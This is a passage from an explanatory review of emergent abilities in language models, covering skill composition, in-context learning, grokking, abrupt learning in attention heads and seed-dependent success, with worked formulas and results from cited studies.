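These results only loosely test Arora and Goyal's prediction that ten times the scale doubles the number of skills a model can combine, because the prediction is about increasing both parameters and training data. The LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters had the same training data. Yu and colleagues judged that the score dropped off at two skills for the smaller model and three for the larger.

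Skill-Mix gives better evidence that models can produce new combinations. A stricter version of the test left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for naming a skill outright. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of its five-skill prompts and 8% of its six-skill prompts. Yu and colleagues estimated that an open collection of training text contained at most 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones. Text memorized from such a collection could therefore explain some of the five-skill answers but almost none of the six-skill ones.

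The estimate treats skills as independent, which the researchers checked only for pairs. They also didn't have GPT-4's training data. If that data was twice as large as the open collection, it could have contained enough five-skill combinations to explain every correct answer. To explain the six-skill answers the same way, it would have had to be about eighty times as large.

### Having the parts is not enough

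A model can know each skill and still fail to combine them. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, trained LLaMA-2 13B further on short texts written by GPT-4. Training on texts that each showed a single skill raised its score on single skills from 46% to 87%, but its score on combinations of three skills rose only from 4% to 5%. Adding texts that combined two or three skills raised the score on combinations of three to 37%.

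These combinations used only literary and rhetorical skills, while the test combined skills such as logic and common sense, which the model had trained on only one at a time. The model had evidently learned something general about combining skills. Arora and Goyal's theory doesn't cover this, because it applies only to skills that are combined in the training text. But the gain shrank for larger combinations, to 9% for four skills and 2% for five.

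Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a model needs examples of combinations before it can learn new ones through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful outputs. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned functions $f$ and $g$ separately, then learned the withheld combination $f(g(x))$ through reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), however, models that had learned the separate steps of some algebra problems improved at chains of three to five problems only if they had already seen examples of two-problem chains.

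The kind of combination may explain some of the disagreement. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills but mostly failed problems that required two of them together. But in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), success on unseen combinations of programming skills rose from near zero to 60–70%. The paper's explanation is that a programmer can often merge two pieces of code, while a mathematical problem may require a new reasoning step to connect its parts.

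If combining skills is partly a skill of its own, a model could learn every skill a task requires well before it can do the task. This would help explain why composite tasks usually emerged no earlier than their parts in Emmy Liu and colleagues' experiments.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that most emergent abilities are really one ability, *in-context learning*, which means doing a task from examples or patterns in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Berti and colleagues report that Lu's team tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks. One exception tested knowledge of Hinduism, which depends on memory, and the other tested the grammar of sentences with nonsense words.

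Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is essential to the other abilities, and that instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) improves performance without producing genuine reasoning.

However, removing the examples also removes information about what the task is. Without that information, a model trained only to continue text may not produce a solution even if it is able to solve the problem. The experiment therefore shows that examples help a model use an ability, but not that the model lacks the ability without them.

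Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, three of Lu's co-authors, looked further at what instruction tuning adds in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025). They compared instruction-tuned models with the original models given examples, mainly using LLaMA-2 13B. The two tended to do well on the same tasks, and the researchers argue that both depend on patterns in the original training data. But two models can do poorly on the same tasks for different reasons. The scores were most alike on the BIG-Bench tasks, where even the original model without examples did about as well as the others, so those scores are weak evidence of what examples or tuning contribute.

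Elhady and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Berti and colleagues describe, link in-context learning to benchmark scores more directly. They trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 further on Basque, with 20% English mixed in for one copy. The two ended with almost the same loss on Basque, but only the copy trained with English jumped on Basque benchmarks, gaining eight percentage points between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

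The other copy had lost nearly all its in-context learning within the first 2,000 steps, measured by simple symbolic puzzles without words. This supports Lu and colleagues' claim that such scores depend on in-context learning. But the copy's weights had also changed much more, which could have damaged other abilities. The result also shows that two models with the same loss can have different abilities, so Du and colleagues' loss threshold can't be a general rule.

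Even if Lu and colleagues are right, in-context learning still needs an explanation. Many of the original reports of emergence came from tests with examples in the prompt. Attributing those results to in-context learning gives them a common cause, but doesn't explain why examples became useful for different tasks at different scales. Researchers have traced part of the mechanism to particular attention heads, the parts of a network that draw on earlier tokens, but Bigoulaeva and colleagues still describe the exact mechanism as an open question.

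Berti and colleagues also object that the models in Lu's study are old. Current systems can do far more. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that the models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

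The gains in coding suggest that Lu and colleagues' list of failures is a poor guide to current systems, but they don't show whether in-context learning caused the improvement. Today's systems have had extensive further training, including reinforcement learning. They also add their own notes and test results to the prompt as they work, so they can learn from the prompt even when nobody supplies an example. To separate these causes, researchers would need to test a current model on unfamiliar tasks, with and without examples, both before and after its further training.

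## What changes inside a network when an ability appears?

Quanta and skill combinations describe a network's abilities without explaining the mechanisms behind them. In a few small networks, researchers have traced a sudden ability to the internal changes that produce it. They understand these changes best in grokking, the delayed rise in accuracy on unseen examples.

### Grokking in modular arithmetic

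In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In their best-known run, a network learned division modulo 97 by training repeatedly on half of the 9,312 possible equations. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network had no information about size or order. Its accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved for 100,000 steps and took almost a million to reach the same level.

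A logarithmic axis makes the rise look more abrupt, as it does with GPT-3's addition scores. On a linear time axis, the rise from the first clear improvement to near-perfect accuracy would take up about nine tenths of the run. The long delay is harder to explain, because the network could already answer every training question.

The delay was longer when the network had less training data. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the researchers trained the network on 25–30% of the equations. In that range, each percentage point they removed meant the network needed 40–50% more steps. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out equations rose at closer to the same time.

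Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The finished network places each number on a circle and adds by rotation. It represents a number $a$ by the sine and cosine of the angle $2\pi k a/113$, for a few values of $k$, and combines these with standard trigonometric identities. The score it gives each possible answer $c$ is approximately

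$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where $k$ takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and each $\alpha_k$ is a constant.

For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which wraps around to 17. When $c = 17$, the difference $a+b-c$ is exactly 113, so every wave completes a whole number of turns and all five cosines equal 1. If every constant is 1, 17 scores 5 and 18 scores about −2. One wave would not be enough, because with $k = 14$ alone, the wrong answer 25 would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1.

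Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing waves from the network's output. Removing any one of the five raised the loss a lot, while removing all the other waves lowered the loss by 70%.

### Progress before the jump

Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was present earlier in training, using what they call *progress measures*. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in its output, so it falls as the rotation method develops. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed. It is low if the network can answer from memory and rises as the network comes to depend on rotation.

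| Phase | Epochs (passes through the training set) | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | begins to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The network therefore builds the general method while its accuracy on unseen pairs is still poor and it still keeps its memorized answers, which are useless for new pairs. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to *weight decay*, a training rule that continually shrinks the weights. The network can answer the training questions with smaller weights by using rotation than by memorizing, so weight decay pushes it toward rotation and eventually removes the memorized solution. The sum of the squared weights falls during circuit formation and drops sharply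 during cleanup, which fits this explanation.

However, weight decay can't be essential to grokking in general, because Power and colleagues' division run grokked without it. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularization (a constraint that discourages overfitting), but the division run used a different task and network and lasted 25 times as many steps. Nanda and colleagues also cite an argument by Thilak and colleagues (2022) that instabilities in the optimizer can act as a hidden form of regularization.

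Progress measures also can't yet predict a jump in advance. The researchers needed the finished network to find the five frequencies, and they say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all evidence for such early warnings is retrospective.

### Is there grokking in language model training?

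Grokking experiments typically repeat a small dataset for a single task thousands of times, whereas language models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times and learn a huge number of tasks together. The experiments also explain a delay during training, not a jump between finished models of different sizes. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown the quantitative results carry over to large-scale pretraining, the initial training on text.

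In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for a similar delay in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training passage as memorized once its loss had become low and stable. They matched groups of passages to similar benchmark questions and found that accuracy on the questions jumped after the loss on the passages had levelled off. The delay differed between groups, so the model had no single moment of grokking.

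These jumps are weak evidence of a sudden change. The researchers grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, so a jump at that time is partly a result of the grouping. Low loss on a passage also doesn't prove memorization, because a model can predict a passage well without having trained on it, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

Their evidence of internal change is more informative. OLMoE sends each input through a selection of subnetworks called experts. After the loss on a group of passages levelled off, the routes for different passages kept becoming more similar. This similarity correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, but the correlation was calculated from at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate.

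Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, which makes it unclear how much of the improvement came from pretraining. They instead tested grammar without fine-tuning, in models with 35 to 130 million parameters. Each test compared the probabilities a model gave to two sentences, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". They separated the pairs by whether the key phrase, in either form, appeared word for word in the training text.

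For five kinds of grammar, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on the pairs with familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps before they did on the other pairs. A sixth kind that met the selection criteria showed no delay, and the researchers left it out of the main analysis. Dividing the pairs at random generally didn't reproduce the delays. But phrases that occur in ordinary text probably contain more common words, which could make them easier even if the model hasn't seen the exact phrase. The delay is also much smaller than in Power and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy on unseen equations took about a thousand times as long to reach the same level as accuracy on the training equations.

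### Abrupt learning and attention

When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, test performance no longer lagged behind training performance, but both losses still dropped sharply after a plateau. A sudden drop in the training loss is called *abrupt learning*. It is a more plausible model of language model training than grokking because it doesn't require a network to memorize its examples first.

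*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied such drops in transformers that saw each example at most once. On six of ten tasks, including binary addition, the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of computation barely improved over a wide range of budgets and then fell quickly. Larger budgets allowed larger models and more data, so the drops also occurred as scale increased. They appeared in the loss on the answer tokens, which is not an all-or-nothing score.

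To look for hidden progress, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read intermediate results from the networks' internal activity. The classifiers detected some of the carried digits before the loss dropped. Deleting this information from networks that had mastered 16-bit addition raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, so the finished networks relied on it. But many of the early features faded in the runs with the largest budgets, and the researchers didn't establish whether the networks had replaced them with something else.

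In language models, part of the missing machinery may be in the attention heads. The weights that a head gives to the earlier tokens are its *attention pattern*. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked these patterns in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. They had ten training runs at each of five sizes, with a different random seed for each run. (The seed fixes random choices such as the initial weights.)

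In one test, the model was given a string of tokens, followed by the same string without its last token, and had to predict the missing token. All ten runs at 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to do this, but some runs of the smaller models never did. The ability appeared at very different times in different runs, though earlier on average in larger models. In the run the researchers plotted in detail, the probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then jumped between neighboring checkpoints.

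The researchers then took the attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint and imposed them on the checkpoint before it, without changing its weights. Doing this for 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. One of these heads attended to the previous token, and another attended to the token to copy. The earlier checkpoint therefore mainly lacked the right attention patterns and could already do the rest of the task. Similar experiments worked for continuing a numbered list and for working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

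However, each of these experiments used a single prompt, and the ability appeared at different times for different prompts of the same kind, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. The checkpoints were also up to 1,000 steps apart, so a change that looks instantaneous could have taken hundreds of steps. Testing single prompts may also help explain why van der Wal and colleagues (2025), as described by Barez and colleagues, found that abilities generally emerged at similar stages in runs with different seeds.

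Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks to study why attention patterns take so long to learn. In one task, each of 16 output bits depended on three of 16 input bits. The network learned the outputs one at a time, and the loss dropped with each. When the researchers nudged the attention heads toward the correct bits, the plateaus in the loss disappeared. In another task, longer sequences lengthened the initial plateau, and with 512 cells per state, networks made no progress in 10,000 steps. The same nudge cut the plateau to about 100 steps.

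More attention heads improved performance on both tasks. The researchers suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so a network with more heads is more likely to find one early. This could help explain why the larger Pythia models learned sooner, although those models differ in other ways too.

### Why copying might start all at once

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, derive a sudden change mathematically for a single attention head that learns to copy the previous token. The head gives every token in a sequence of length $L$ a score, and a function called *softmax* converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If the correct token's score is higher than all the others by $s$, its weight is

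$$a = \frac{e^s}{e^s + L - 1}$$

The theory is Bayesian, which means that it starts with a probability for each attention pattern and updates it using the training data. In simplified form, the most probable pattern after training on $P$ sequences is the one that minimizes

$$\frac{s^2}{g} - F(a, P)$$

The first term, where $g$ is a constant, penalizes moving away from uniform attention. $F$ measures how well the pattern fits the data, and it grows with both $a$ and $P$.

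The jump comes from the shape of softmax. With 25 tokens, uniform attention gives the correct token a weight of 4%. Raising $s$ to 2 increases this only to 24%, while $s = 4$ gives 69% and $s = 6$ gives 94%. The drawbacks of small increases in $s$ soon outweigh the benefits, but a large increase can be worthwhile if there is enough data. The best solution therefore switches from nearly uniform attention to strong copying at a critical value of $P$, without passing through intermediate values.

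Networks trained in the ordinary way closely matched this prediction, and their loss dropped sharply at about 300 training sequences. When the researchers replaced softmax with a linear function, the copying pattern developed gradually.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that the softmax transition gives no advance signal, unlike the hidden progress in Nanda and colleagues' networks. But their formula gives the critical amount of data, roughly proportional to $L(\ln L)^2$, so someone who understood a task this well could forecast the jump. The theory compares networks trained on different amounts of data, so it doesn't show that one network must change suddenly during training. It also covers only a single layer with a single head.

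Copying the previous token is the first half of an *induction head*, a mechanism that completes repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier in the prompt and "A" appears again, the mechanism finds the "B" that followed the first "A" and predicts it again. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Olsson and colleagues (2022) in which induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, just as in-context learning improved sharply, while the overall loss showed only a small bump.

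Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In-context learning then improved earlier in deeper models, and appeared in one-layer models that otherwise never acquired it. This is stronger evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning than the fact that both appear at the same time. If Lu and colleagues are right that in-context learning underlies most emergent abilities, a single change inside the network could affect results on many tests at once. But Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads developed gradually and only their combined effect appeared suddenly.

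### Different seeds, different outcomes

If the time a model takes to find an attention pattern is partly random, so is whether it finds the pattern before training ends. Suppose the chance of finding it is the same at every step. With an average waiting time of $T$ steps, the probability of success within 143,000 steps, the length of a Pythia run, is

$$1 - e^{-143{,}000/T}$$

The chance of success is 38% if the average waiting time $T$ is 300,000, 76% if it is 100,000, and 99% if it is 30,000. If the average waiting time fell gradually as models grew, the chance of success would therefore rise gradually, even though each model either succeeds or fails.

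Rosie Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured this chance directly. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and one that did badly. As size increased, the most common score jumped, but the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually.

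Researchers usually train only one model at each size, which can make a gradual change in the probability of success look like a threshold. Suppose the chance of success is 20%, 50% and 80% at three successive sizes. With one run per size, there is a 64% chance that the results will show a single jump from failure to success, at a size determined by luck. There is also a 20% chance that a larger model will fail after a smaller one has succeeded.

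The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. There was still a threshold despite the random variation: no network with fewer than three layers did well on the longer additions, and the successful group appeared abruptly at three. An ability can therefore become possible at a much smaller model size than the one at which most runs acquire it.

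Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights. They made 80 such models for each mixture of news articles and MMLU exam questions, then trained them further on that mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, some runs scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. When the share of exam questions was above 20%, all the runs scored around chance or better. A model three times as large consistently scored around chance or better with the 10% mixture.

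Guessing on these four-option questions would give 25%, so a score near zero means a model failed to answer in the required format. The ability that appeared suddenly was largely the ability to answer multiple-choice questions at all, rather than knowledge of the subjects. But the models' losses on the exam questions also formed separate groups, while their ordinary training losses varied smoothly around a single peak.

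A training run can fail because the model consistently follows a wrong rule. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one. Most three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules gave different results. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

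Nobody has run a comparable experiment on large models trained from scratch. The Qwen runs shared almost all their initial weights, so they may vary less than independent runs, or in different ways. Waiting time may not explain the failures at addition either, because the researchers trained those networks until they had mastered the lengths in the training set. GPT-3's published addition scores come from one model at each size, so we can't tell whether the jump would have come at a different size with another seed.
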